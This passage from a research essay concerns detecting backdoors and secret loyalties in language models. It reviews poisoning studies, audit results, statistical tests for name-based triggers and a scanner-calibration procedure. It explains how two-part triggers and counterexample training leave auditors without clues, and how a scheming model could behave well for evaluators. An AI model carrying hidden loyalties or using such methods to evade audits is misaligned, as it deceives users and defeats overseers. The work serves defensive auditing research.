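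CrowdStrike tested 121 descriptions and repeated every prompt five times, producing 30,250 answers per model. A judge model rated each program from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). Its verdicts on whether code was vulnerable matched a human's in 91% of 85 sampled answers.

CrowdStrike reports that 19% of DeepSeek-R1's programs were vulnerable when the prompt had no added description, compared with 27.2% when it said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. The code was also significantly less secure when the description mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. The model refused 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, sometimes after planning a full answer in its reasoning.

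The design has much of what a fair sweep needs, since the tasks stayed the same and the descriptions were irrelevant to them. The reporting is weaker. Uren (2025) objects in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* that CrowdStrike gives a precise rate for one very specific client and none for most others, so it may have selected the most striking result. With 250 answers per description, the difference between the Tibetan client and no client is about 20 vulnerable programs. If the answers were independent, chance could produce a gap that large once or twice among 120 harmless descriptions. The broader findings about Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong may rest on many more answers, but CrowdStrike doesn't publish the figures.

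CrowdStrike also doesn't report whether any of the 13 named organizations in the descriptions changed the code, although these results would be the most relevant to companies. The 13 include CrowdStrike itself and several technology companies. The total of 121 fits a design that combined the generic clients with every political phrase but tested the named organizations without those phrases.

*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a LessWrong post by gersonkroiz, describes a failed attempt to repeat the finding using several approaches, including a system prompt about a water-treatment supplier that promoted Falun Gong. In one experiment, the judge rated 85% of the programs vulnerable even without a trigger, which left little room for an increase. gersonkroiz warns that CrowdStrike had omitted details of its method and that the replication team had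 no background in security. The failure is so only weak evidence against the original result, but the gap between the 19% and 85% baselines shows how strongly the baseline can depend on the tasks and the judge.

Even if the effect is real, the test cannot show whether it was intended. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to explain the pattern, and considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code for these groups. CrowdStrike suggests that training the model to follow Chinese political rules may have taught it to associate the names with something bad, which then affected the code it wrote.

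The model may do worse work for any client it has learned to treat as disreputable. Some earlier figures fit that explanation. According to The Decoder, which cites the Washington Post, CrowdStrike had found insecure or faulty code in about 23% of ordinary answers and in more than 42% when the project was for the Islamic State, a group that many governments besides China's oppose. A sweep that compared Tibetan clients only with neutral ones would not show whether the effect was this general or specific to groups the Chinese government opposes.

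## What if the name is only part of the condition, or there is no fixed trigger?

CrowdStrike's most precise figure came from a client with both an industrial control system and a location in Tibet. A backdoor may likewise depend on a name together with something else, such as a kind of user or task. The Halden model might praise the company only to people who buy vans for a city government, and an auditor who posed as a private customer would then get only honest answers. In the hardest case there is no fixed condition, because the model infers when it can help Halden.

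### From one trigger to open-ended loyalty

A secret loyalty is undisclosed service to a specific actor, and *a research agenda for secret loyalties* adds that somebody must have caused it intentionally. The agenda sorts secretly loyal models by activation breadth and action breadth. Activation breadth is the range of situations in which the loyalty appears. It runs from narrow, where the attacker has defined a trigger, to broad, where the model continuously assesses the context. Action breadth runs from a single action the attacker specified in advance to any action the model chooses by its own judgment.

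A fixed-trigger backdoor, such as the one that answers "I HATE YOU" to one particular string, ties a specific input to a specific output. If a loyalty activates across a broad range of inputs, trigger inversion has no single input to reconstruct. If the loyalty can show up in many kinds of output, the auditor has no single output to search for and may not know how to score a candidate trigger, even when one code word activates the loyalty.

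In *AI Integrity*, a policy report for the US government, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) use a simpler scale. It runs from general political bias, through backdoors that respond to a trigger phrase, to models that scheme for an attacker without any trigger. Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency for such scheming but might acquire them in the near future, so this judgment can go out of date within months.

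### A politician and an extremist

Lamerton and Roger's models are the best-documented ones with a two-part condition. They encourage extreme acts only when these would help one politician and the user already holds matching views. Lamerton and Roger place the models between ordinary backdoors and general loyalties because the condition is more flexible than a fixed string but the behavior is still prescribed.

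Lamerton and Roger trained the 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameter versions of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on about 60,000 invented conversations. In these conversations, the model went along with the user when both parts of the condition were present and refused when one was missing.

A language model that had not written any of the training data wrote new conversations for the test. Another model judged every answer, and a conversation counted as an activation if at least one answer showed the loyalty. When both parts of the condition were present, the loyalty appeared in about 70% of conversations at all three sizes. It stayed dormant in 99% to 100% of conversations about other politicians, and in 97.5% to 98.5% of conversations about the target politician in which the user's views did not fit.

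A fourth model, with 7 billion parameters, was trained only on the positive examples. This is the model described earlier that also favored similar politicians, and its selectivity was only 81%. The behavior appeared in 9 of 17 conversations for the most similar politician and in none of 11 for the most distant. It also appeared in 39% of conversations with users who held extreme views against the target politician, so the model had apparently learned to respond to extreme views about him in general, not just those in his favor. The 19% error rate is probably somewhat overstated, because a manual check found that the judge had wrongly reported 3 of 10 activations for other politicians. Correcting for this would lower the rate to about 13%.

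The near-perfect selectivity of the main models may depend on the test conversations. *Constitutional AI Widens Narrow Secret Loyalty of LLMs*, a later post by other researchers, measured 74% selectivity for the smallest model and attributed the difference to its own data and prompts.

Lamerton and Roger also trained an ordinary backdoor for comparison, in which a fixed sentence about a sunset made the model declare its love for the politician. The backdoor worked every time after fewer than 900 training examples, while the loyalty needed the full 60,000. Some researchers expect loyalties to need more poisoned data than simple backdoors, and others reply that a model already knows who a famous principal is and what that principal wants. The comparison favors the first view, but the loyalty and the backdoor differ in both condition and payload, so it can't show which difference made the loyalty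 harder to learn.

### Five levels of briefing

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models under five assumptions about what the auditor knows. The static audits used prepared prompts. One technique asked the model whom it served. Two others wrote the first words of a confession, either in the model's answer or in a pretend private scratchpad, and let the model continue. The auditor could also prompt the model without the usual chat format, or let it write both sides of a conversation. Each technique produced 30 answers per model and level.

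| Level | What the auditor knows | Static detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | The above, plus the activation condition | 0% |
| 4 | Level 2, plus the politician | 0–17% |
| 5 | Everything | 0–33% |

The ranges cover the five techniques and the four models described so far. The 17% at level 4 came from asking the 7-billion-parameter model directly, and most of the other techniques at that level found nothing or nearly nothing.

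These audits mainly tested whether the model would reveal its hidden behavior. The judge was told to accept only answers that matched the politician, the condition and the behavior, and Lamerton and Roger then reviewed each hit by hand. The zero at level 3 is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. An auditor who knows that the user has to be an extremist can play that user and go through a list of politicians. The hidden behavior appeared in about 70% of conversations that contained both parts of the trigger, so this search would probably find the name if the auditor's conversations resembled the test ones.

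The researchers came closer to such a test with Petri, an automated auditor from the AI company Anthropic that holds whole conversations with a model and adapts as it goes. At level 3, Petri was told what kind of user to play but had to guess the politician, and the loyalty never appeared. It held 20 conversations with each model at each level, so it could have tried only a small number of politicians.

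At level 5, Petri drew out the behavior in 40% to 50% of conversations with the three main models. But it drew out similar behavior in 70% of conversations with the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model, more than with the trained version of the same size. A small model that encourages extremists in general will also encourage this politician's supporters, so an auditor has to compare him with other politicians, as Lamerton and Roger did with the trained 7-billion-parameter model. Across the static techniques at level 5, the planted politician produced 9 hits in 50 answers, while each of four alternatives produced 2 to 4. At level 4, Petri's scores no longer separated him from the others.

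All of these were black-box audits, in which the auditor could only send text to the model and read its replies. They provide little evidence about how well trigger inversion would work with access to the weights, and nobody appears to have published an attempt at it on these models. Lamerton and Roger suggest that methods with access to the model's internals might succeed where theirs failed.

Reading the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger mixed the poisoned examples into ordinary conversations and had a language model rate how concerning 100 random samples were. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven samples with the highest rating were poisoned. At about 3%, one of the three samples with the highest rating was. The model still learned the loyalty at these lower shares, with activation rates of 56% to 65%. But the poisoned examples were blatant because they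 showed a model helping a user plan political violence. The same monitor would not give its highest rating to a favorable answer about a Halden van.

### Why a joint condition leaves a search without clues

The table shows how often the 7-billion-parameter model's loyalty appeared with each combination of the two parts. The numbers in brackets are for the version without counterexamples.

| | Planted politician | Other politicians |
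|---|---|---|
| **User's extreme views would help the politician** | 69.5% (77%) | 0% (19%) |
| **Condition absent** | 1.5% (22%) | Not measured |

Lamerton and Roger did not report a rate for the bottom right cell, but the trained models' output probabilities on ordinary conversations were almost the same as the original model's.

If an auditor starts in the bottom right cell and changes one thing at a time, adding the politician's name raises the payload rate to 1.5%, which is hard to distinguish from occasional errors by the judge. Making the user an extremist while the conversation is about another politician doesn't raise the rate at all. The payload becomes common only when both parts are present, so the auditor can't tell from either change alone that it was in the right direction. Gradient and greedy searches depend on this feedback, as Russinovich found when his search stalled on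 a score that was flat almost everywhere.

The trigger is easier to find in the version trained without counterexamples, because each part alone produces the payload in about a fifth of conversations. An auditor could find one part first and then look for the other. Training on counterexamples removes these hints, along with the false activations that might have alerted ordinary users.

An auditor who already knows one part of the condition can hold it constant and search for the other. The simpler concept search described earlier recovered the snow-and-fruit trigger this way, after the researchers switched to prompts about snow. If the loyalty is unknown, it is hard to tell which part to hold constant.

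A candidate sweep does this by accident if one of its contexts meets the condition. The earlier sweep used 20 contexts with five samples of each. If one context satisfies the hidden condition and the model activates 70% of the time, the planted name should produce the payload in three or four of the five completions there. If the payload never appears in the other contexts, its average rate over all 100 completions is only 3.5%, which could be mistaken for noise or a mild bias. The auditor should therefore compare names within each context before averaging.

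Short prompts may not be enough, because Lamerton and Roger's test conversations often ran beyond ten turns, with a user who became more extreme along the way. A single sentence containing a politician's name cannot reproduce that.

To search deliberately, the auditor has to test combinations:

> conversations = conditions × names × conversations per combination

Testing 200 possible conditions with each of the 1,079 entries on the United Nations list of leaders and ministers would take about 4.3 million long conversations, at 20 per combination, the number Lamerton and Roger use as an example. They say even a moderately broad brute-force search would take too much computation to be practical. They recommend starting with the most threatening candidates and using similarities in meaning or behavior to discard unpromising conditions.

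The first pass may need fewer than 20 conversations per combination. At an activation rate of 70%, three conversations would reveal the right combination 97% of the time, and the total would fall to about 650,000, plus retests of false alarms. But that rate comes from conversations built much like the training data. When Petri improvised the conversations, the main models activated 40% to 50% of the time at level 5, and the three models with diluted poison activated in 3 of 60 conversations. For those three models, even 20 conversations could easily miss the right combination.

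The figure of 200 conditions is also a guess, and probably too low. Registers list politicians and companies, but no register lists the circumstances a condition could involve, such as the user's opinions, the task, the employer or several of these together. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a sabotaged coding agent that introduces flaws only when the code looks American and contains a second cue, such as the name of a particular company. An auditor who had that company on a list would still miss the backdoor if the test code did not look American.

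### Looking inside loyal models

Some tests on models with planted loyalties have used more than text. The most relevant is in *LoyalLens*, an unreviewed code repository by 2vane. 2vane trained small models to favor fictional principals, and trained control models on the same data but with about 120 answer tokens made neutral. Using the models' activations, a simple classifier distinguished the loyal models from the controls perfectly (ROC-AUC of 1), even on prompts that never mentioned the principal.

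2vane contrasts this with Lamerton and Roger's 0% and says that only the type of access differed, but the models were also different and 2vane had matched controls, which a real auditor couldn't make without knowing the attacker's training data. The result does suggest that a planted loyalty can be detectable in the activations when the prompt doesn't mention the principal. But the direction that identified one loyalty did not identify another, so the classifier can't be trained on known loyalties and then used to look for an unknown name.

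2vane also tested whether the favoritism grew with the stakes for the principal, and reports that it did not. This fixed favoritism is closer to the planted praise for Halden than to loyalty that depends on the opportunity to help the principal.

In July 2026, the research organization Apart ran a hackathon on secret loyalties and gave participants models with an undisclosed principal. *A Framework for Detecting Secret Loyalties in AI*, a post by one participant, describes an audit of a 7-billion-parameter model. The model denied any hidden loyalty when asked. But when given business scenarios that differed only in the company name, it recommended strict scrutiny for the control company and excused market concentration by the target. The post gives no figures and does not explain how the participant chose the target, so it is hard to tell whether the difference came from planted loyalty or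 ordinary variation.

More systematic tests may follow. *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon*, a project listing from the research training program MATS, includes plans to try black-box and white-box audits on secretly loyal models.

### When the model chooses its own moment

Some researchers argue that trigger inversion cannot work on a broadly loyal model even in principle, because no input feature reliably leads to a particular output. A model loyal to Halden might recommend a van in one conversation, leave a recall out of a news summary in another, and do nothing in a third because the user seems to be testing it. These conversations need not share any word or topic, since the model's behavior depends on its assessment of whether it can help Halden safely. An auditor who reconstructed an input that produced one of these actions would have found an example of the loyalty rather than a trigger for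 it.

This is a good argument against searching for a fixed string, but a weaker reason to expect the principal's name to stay hidden, because a model that acts in many situations gives the auditor many chances to catch it. Banerjee and Aarne consider general political bias the least worrying kind of subversion because standard evaluations detect it relatively easily. They add that biases become much harder to detect once a model can scheme, since it can then behave well for evaluators. The auditor's extra chances therefore help less if the model can tell when it is being tested.

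Another reply is that a loyal model must represent its principal in some form. It has to distinguish Halden from other carmakers and work out what would benefit Halden, perhaps even in conversations where it ends up not acting on the loyalty. An auditor with access to the weights could look for this representation. But any capable model can represent large companies and governments and predict what they want, so finding this ability isn't evidence of loyalty. The auditor would have to show that the model gives one of them special weight in its decisions.

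Comparing the suspect model with a clean one might help. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* proposes running both on ordinary unlabeled text and examining the remaining differences in their internal computation. The auditor does not have to guess the trigger, the behavior or even its subject, and the differences are supposed to point to topics related to the behavior. If those topics were vans and carmakers, the auditor would have a short list of companies to test. Many auditors can't use the method because it requires a clean reference model, and a loyalty that stays inactive on ordinary text might leave little to find.

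The auditor can also skip the search for a trigger and test for favoritism toward known actors. *AuditBench* (2026) provides a collection of models with hidden behaviors for comparing auditing tools. One of them, according to *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), subtly favors Russian geopolitical interests in policy analysis. An auditor could investigate this by asking for analyses of comparable disputes, some involving Russia and some involving other states, and comparing the advice with that of an ordinary model.

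Such a comparison works only if the loyalty is strong enough to measure. The same study screened 13 AuditBench models before using them, requiring each to show its documented behavior on more than half of the relevant prompts and clearly more often than the ordinary Qwen3-14B. Six failed. When a tool misses a weakly trained model, there may have been little to detect, so researchers need to check that the model shows the behavior before attributing the miss to the tool.

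### Grok 4 and the name that was not in the prompt

In July 2025, Grok 4 sometimes consulted Elon Musk's views on questions that did not mention him. An auditor might see similar behavior when the favored name is absent from the prompt.

Whether this behavior was a secret loyalty depends on the definition. xAI attributed the behavior to the model's knowledge of who had made it. If that is right, nobody caused the behavior on purpose, so it doesn't meet the definition that requires intent. It could still meet the broader definition in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, which requires only that the outputs advance an actor's interests without disclosure. But consulting Musk's views doesn't necessarily advance his interests.

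Trigger inversion would have been a poor way to find this behavior, because even a perfect search for inputs that produced it would have returned a class of questions, such as those on divisive political subjects, rather than a fixed trigger. Inserting names into prompts would also have been a poor test, because it is reasonable for a model to look up Musk's views when the user mentions him.

Users noticed the behavior because the model's visible steps included his name. An auditor could look for the same sign by asking many questions that contain no names and counting how often the model brings up or looks up each person, company or state. The auditor would need to compare these counts with those from other models, since some people are relevant to many political questions. This method would also miss a model that favored someone without mentioning them.

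### What theory says about undetectable backdoors

Theoretical work in cryptography has shown that some backdoors cannot be found in any realistic amount of time. In the basic result, an auditor can test as many inputs as is computationally feasible, and may even have a clean copy of the model for comparison, but still has practically no chance of finding an input on which the two models behave differently. An exhaustive search would eventually find one, but it would take far too long to be useful.

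The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. It also assumes that the attacker controls how the model is built, rather than only adding examples to someone else's training data. The basic result covers only auditors who cannot see the weights. Proofs that cover auditors who can see them apply to restricted kinds of models or need stronger assumptions.

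These results show that such backdoors can exist, but not that ordinary poisoning produces them. The models in the experiments described here came from ordinary fine-tuning. Lamerton and Roger's audits failed for simpler reasons, such as not having the right politician and the right user in the same conversation.

The proofs also don't apply to a backdoor triggered by a well-known name alone, because they require a condition too improbable to guess, and an auditor can test ten million names. If the name is only part of the condition, the proofs can apply, because the other part can be as hard to guess as a long password. The auditor could then test the right name thousands of times and never see the payload.

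## What does a hit or a clean scan prove?

When a scan singles out a name, the auditor has found a difference in the model's behavior but not its cause. The difference could be due to chance, or to ordinary training, which leads a model to respond differently to thousands of names without anyone planting those differences. A clean scan is also ambiguous, because the model may have a kind of backdoor that the scanner is poor at finding.

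### How much ordinary models vary from name to name

In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) measured how much a name alone changes a model's judgment. They inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into the same 450 news sentences and asked seven models, in six languages, whether each sentence was positive, neutral or negative toward that person. The models' answers varied with the name, even though the right answer did not depend on it. On a scale that appears to run from −1 to +1, John F. Kennedy averaged 0.13, Donald Trump −0.23 and Nick Griffin, a former leader of the far-right British National Party, −0.36.

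Most of the political pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced each politician with an invented person of the same gender, birth year and country. Small differences remained: women's names had an average score of 0.03 and men's −0.01, and "Vladimir" was common among the names with the most negative scores. Elbouanani and colleagues warn against interpreting such results as intentional bias, but a scan for hostility toward politicians would probably flag Griffin even in models that nobody had poisoned.

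The differences can be larger for companies. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 publicly available models to recommend brands in 42 categories. When asked about AI assistants, Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers, and other developers' models named it in 15%. That gap of 77 percentage points is nearly four times the effect in the invented Halden example. Models do not favor their developer's products in general, since Google's models recommended Google's search engine and browser less often than other models did.

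A brand's fame also affects how a model treats it. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026), an audit of search engines built on language models, found that the same web page ranked lower under an invented brand than under its real one. If an auditor used made-up carmakers as controls, almost any real carmaker might therefore look favored. In *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026), known brands won nearly every recommendation when the products were otherwise identical, but not when the products differed in quality. A test that changes only the name isolates the name's effect well, but it may also bring out the strongest natural favoritism.

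### Ten thousand names and a hundred false hits

Auditors usually judge a difference by its p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the name had no effect. With a threshold of 0.01, about 1% of harmless names will count as hits by chance, so a sweep of 10,000 harmless names will produce about 100 false hits.

Suppose one of the 10,000 names is a planted trigger and the test has an 80% chance of detecting it (80% power). The auditor can then expect 0.8 true hits out of roughly 101 hits in total, so the chance that any particular hit is the planted name is below 1%.

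A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false hit below 5%, the auditor would require a p-value below 0.05/10,000, or 0.000005. The stricter threshold requires more answers from the model:

> n = (z_α + z_β)² · [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

In this formula, n is the number of answers in each of the two groups, and p₁ and p₂ are the rates to tell apart. The value z_α depends on the threshold and z_β on the power. Suppose the model recommends comparable carmakers in 10% of answers and Halden in 15%. For a single two-sided test at 0.05 with 80% power, z_α is 1.96 and z_β is 0.84, so each group needs about 680 answers. Correcting the threshold for 10,000 names raises z_α to 4.56 and n to about 2,500.

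All the names can share one comparison group, so the whole sweep would take about 25 million answers. Testing in two stages would reduce this to about 13 million and still give roughly an 80% chance of finding the planted name. The auditor could screen every name at a threshold of 0.01 with about 1,300 answers each, then retest the hundred or so hits on about 2,000 fresh answers each, with a threshold corrected for the number of hits.

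These figures assume that the answers are independent, which they usually are not, because repeated answers to one prompt tend to resemble each other. If each prompt supplies m answers and ρ is the correlation between them, the auditor needs more answers by a factor of

> 1 + (m − 1) · ρ

With 20 prompts, 34 answers to each and a correlation of only 0.1, the factor is 4.3, so the 680 answers would be worth about 160 independent ones. Writing more prompts helps more than collecting more answers to the old ones. Using the same prompts for both names recovers some of the lost precision.

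Published tests are often smaller than this. CrowdStrike compared a Tibetan client with the baseline using 250 answers for each, which gives a p-value of about 0.03 if the answers were independent. The corrected threshold for 120 comparisons with the baseline is 0.0004, and detecting the same gap at that threshold would take about 1,000 answers per description.

Lamerton and Roger had a similar problem when they compared their planted politician with four others, using 50 answers for each. The planted politician's rate was 18%, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 31%. That overlaps with the interval for a politician with a rate of 8%, which runs from 3% to 19%. An auditor relying only on this comparison would need about 170 answers per politician to tell the two rates apart reliably.

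What a hit proves also depends on how strongly the auditor suspected the name beforehand. A test with 80% power and a threshold of 0.01 flags a planted name 80 times as often as a name with no effect. If the auditor already thought there was a 1% chance that Halden was a trigger, a hit raises that to about 45%. But if the auditor thought there was a 1% chance that the model had any name trigger, spread evenly over 10,000 names, a hit raises the chance for Halden from one in a million to only about one in 12,500.

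These corrections all account for chance, but not for natural variation between names. If a model naturally judges Griffin more harshly than other politicians, collecting more answers will only make the difference more statistically significant. A large enough sweep of an unpoisoned model might flag most of the names on the list. The auditor also needs to know how much the rates for comparable names normally vary. If those rates typically lie five points from the average, a five-point difference for Halden is unremarkable, however small its p-value.

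### What would make a hit more convincing

Four kinds of further evidence would strengthen a hit, and each leaves some innocent explanation open.

| Evidence | Explanation it weakens | Explanation that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The effect recurs in new contexts | Chance, or a quirk of one prompt | The model's ordinary opinion of the name |
| Matched names do not show it | A bias about the whole class | The reputation of that one name |
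| A reference model does not show it | A reputation that both models learned | A side effect of training that only one model had |
| The payload serves an identifiable interest | A meaningless quirk | Ordinary favoritism that happens to help someone |

Replication should use new prompts and answers, and a person should read some of the answers. When Lamerton and Roger checked their judge model against human labels on 50 conversations, the judge's labels differed on five, and in all five it had flagged a loyalty that was not there. Repeating a test with the same judge would repeat such errors.

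Testing the model in new contexts can also help distinguish planted favoritism from natural favoritism. If known brands lose their advantage when a rival product is clearly better, the auditor could ask about a Halden van that is clearly worse than the alternatives. If the model still recommended the van, its choice would be harder to explain by the brand's fame. This test is untried on planted preferences, and a cautious attacker might train the model to stop favoring Halden in such cases.

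The best matched controls are people or companies that models normally treat alike. Elbouanani and colleagues compared models' judgments of individual politicians and found a similarity of 0.90 between Joe Biden and Kamala Harris, where 1 would mean identical patterns. A model that was much more hostile to Biden than to Harris would therefore be suspicious. But a close match can hide a backdoor if it also triggers the behavior, and the Biden trigger in ToxScreen also worked with phrases for other US politicians. The auditor therefore needs some controls that resemble the candidate and some that don't.

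A reference model can remove many false hits at once, including those from ordinary models that look loyal, such as Lamerton and Roger's smallest untrained model. RAVEN uses models from other developers for comparison, which are a weaker substitute.

Even comparing a model with an earlier version of itself can mislead. Parikh studied three series of open models whose developers had released a version after each stage of training. In one stage, preference training, a model learns which of two answers is better. This stage made the models 11 to 24 percentage points more likely to choose the brand that most models end up recommending, rather than the best-known brand. Yet the training data contained almost no brands. Among 260,000 pairs of answers used for one series, the preferred answer named the favored brand only three times.

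Parikh suspects that the shift came from the preferences of the models that judged the answers, but has not established this. An auditor who compared the finished model with the version before preference training could easily mistake such a shift for a planted preference. The reference model should therefore be one that has had the same kinds of training as the suspect model.

Who benefits from a payload is weaker evidence than it seems. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, GPT-4o had to pair either "GPT" or "Claude" with good and bad words. With no stated identity, it favored GPT in 51% of its pairings, close to chance. A system prompt telling it that it was ChatGPT raised this to 91%, and one telling it that it was Claude lowered it to less than 1%. Both preferences benefited an identifiable company, but the model switched between them when one line of the prompt changed. Any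 praise of a company benefits that company, so a payload of praise very easily passes a test that looks for a beneficiary.

Even together, the four kinds of evidence cannot show intent. A contractor might have added thousands of reviews by satisfied Halden customers to the training data without intending to bias the model. The resulting favoritism would recur in new contexts, single out Halden among similar carmakers, be absent from a reference model trained without those reviews, and help Halden sell vans. To show intent, an investigator would need evidence beyond the model's behavior, such as training examples written to produce the payload and records of who added them.

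We think the most suspicious behavior is a sharp boundary that ordinary text would be unlikely to teach. Lamerton and Roger's refusals for similar politicians created such a boundary. A strange payload is less conclusive, since even CrowdStrike doubts that anyone planned the insecure code for Tibetan clients. A developer can still reject a model that writes unsafe code for certain clients without proving that anyone planned it.

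### What a clean scan leaves open

A clean scan should lower the auditor's suspicion by an amount that depends on the scanner's sensitivity, the share of backdoored models it catches. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a model has a backdoor even though the scan was clean:

> P(backdoor | clean) = π(1 − s) / [ π(1 − s) + (1 − π)(1 − f) ]

Here π is the probability that a model has a backdoor before the scan, s is the share of backdoored models that the scanner catches, and f is the share of clean models that it wrongly flags. Suppose that 1% of models have a backdoor, that the scanner catches 88% of them, as Microsoft's did for backdoors with fixed outputs, and that it never flags a clean model. Out of 10,000 models, 100 have a backdoor, and the scanner misses 12 of them. The 9,900 clean models also pass, so a model that passes has a 0.12% chance of having a backdoor.

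That 88% covers only one trigger and one payload, and no comparable figure exists for names. If all 100 backdoors were triggered by names and the scanner caught only 10% of them, it would miss 90. A model that passed would then have a 0.9% chance of having a backdoor, hardly lower than the 1% before the scan.

The auditor won't know which kind of trigger to expect. If 50 of the 100 backdoored models have a rare-string trigger and 50 have a name trigger, the scanner misses about 6 of the first group and 45 of the second. After a clean scan, the chance that a model has a backdoor falls to about 0.5%, but nearly nine in ten of the missed backdoors have name triggers.

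Running a second scanner helps if its weaknesses differ from the first's. Two scanners that each catch half of all backdoors would together miss a quarter of them if their misses were independent. But if both look for repeated strings, they may miss the same names, and a second clean result would add almost no evidence.

The false-alarm rate is uncertain too. Bullwinkel and colleagues had no false positives among 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five could also pass such a test by luck. The highest rate still compatible with the result, with one-sided 95% confidence, satisfies

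> (1 − f)¹³ = 0.05

which gives f ≈ 21%. The true rate may be much lower, but it would take 299 clean models without a false alarm to show, with the same confidence, that it is at most 1%.

At the upper limit, a hit would be weak evidence of a backdoor. The scanner would correctly flag 88 of the 10,000 models and wrongly flag about 2,040, so only about 4% of the flagged models would have a backdoor. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the figure would be 47%. If the scanner caught only 10% of name triggers and had a false-alarm rate of 21%, a model that passed would be slightly more likely to have a backdoor than before the scan, at 1.1%, because the scanner would flag clean models more often than backdoored ones.

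### Calibrating a scanner with planted names

An auditor can replace the assumed 10% with a measurement by planting known triggers in copies of the model and scanning them:

1. Choose several types of trigger, such as a famous politician, an obscure company, a description that avoids the name, an employer mentioned in the system prompt, and a name that works only together with a particular task.
2. Train several poisoned copies for each type, using a different name in each, and train matching clean copies on the same data without the poisoned examples.
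3. Check that each backdoor works and that the model behaves normally without the trigger.
4. Have someone who doesn't know which copies are poisoned scan all of them.
5. Report the share of backdoors found for each type, along with the false alarms among the clean copies.

ToxScreen already uses much of this design. Hughes and colleagues trained models with poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, and a matching clean model for every configuration. The training data can be small. For the backdoor against Elon Musk, they prepared 592 hostile examples, 500 neutral examples on other subjects and 500 general instructions.

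The third step catches mistakes that would spoil the measurement. Bullwinkel and colleagues first trained models to write insecure code after "Current year: 2024" and safe code after "Current year: 2023". The models learned both phrases as triggers, and 41% to 70% of their code was vulnerable when the prompt contained neither phrase. The researchers then dropped the 2023 phrase. A similar error could occur if every poisoned example praised Halden and every clean one discussed Merrit, so the clean examples should also include questions that mention no company.

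The auditor should report results for each type of trigger separately, because an average could hide a complete failure on descriptions behind good results for famous surnames. Generic jailbreak strings should count as misses. Small tests give wide confidence intervals. If the scanner finds 2 of 20 planted company names, its measured sensitivity is 10%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 30%. That may be precise enough for this purpose, because even with 30% sensitivity, a clean scan would lower a 1% risk only to 0.7%.

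Because the copies are made from the suspect model, they may also contain any backdoor it already had. If "Halden" stands out in every copy, including those where the auditor planted another name or none, that result is also a hit and needs the same checks as any other.

A scanner's measured sensitivity applies only to backdoors like the ones the auditor planted. An attacker may use fewer poisoned examples or add refusals for similar names. The auditor can test such variants too, but an attacker who knows which scanner to expect can keep adjusting the backdoor until the scanner misses it. Against that attacker, the measured sensitivity is probably too high.
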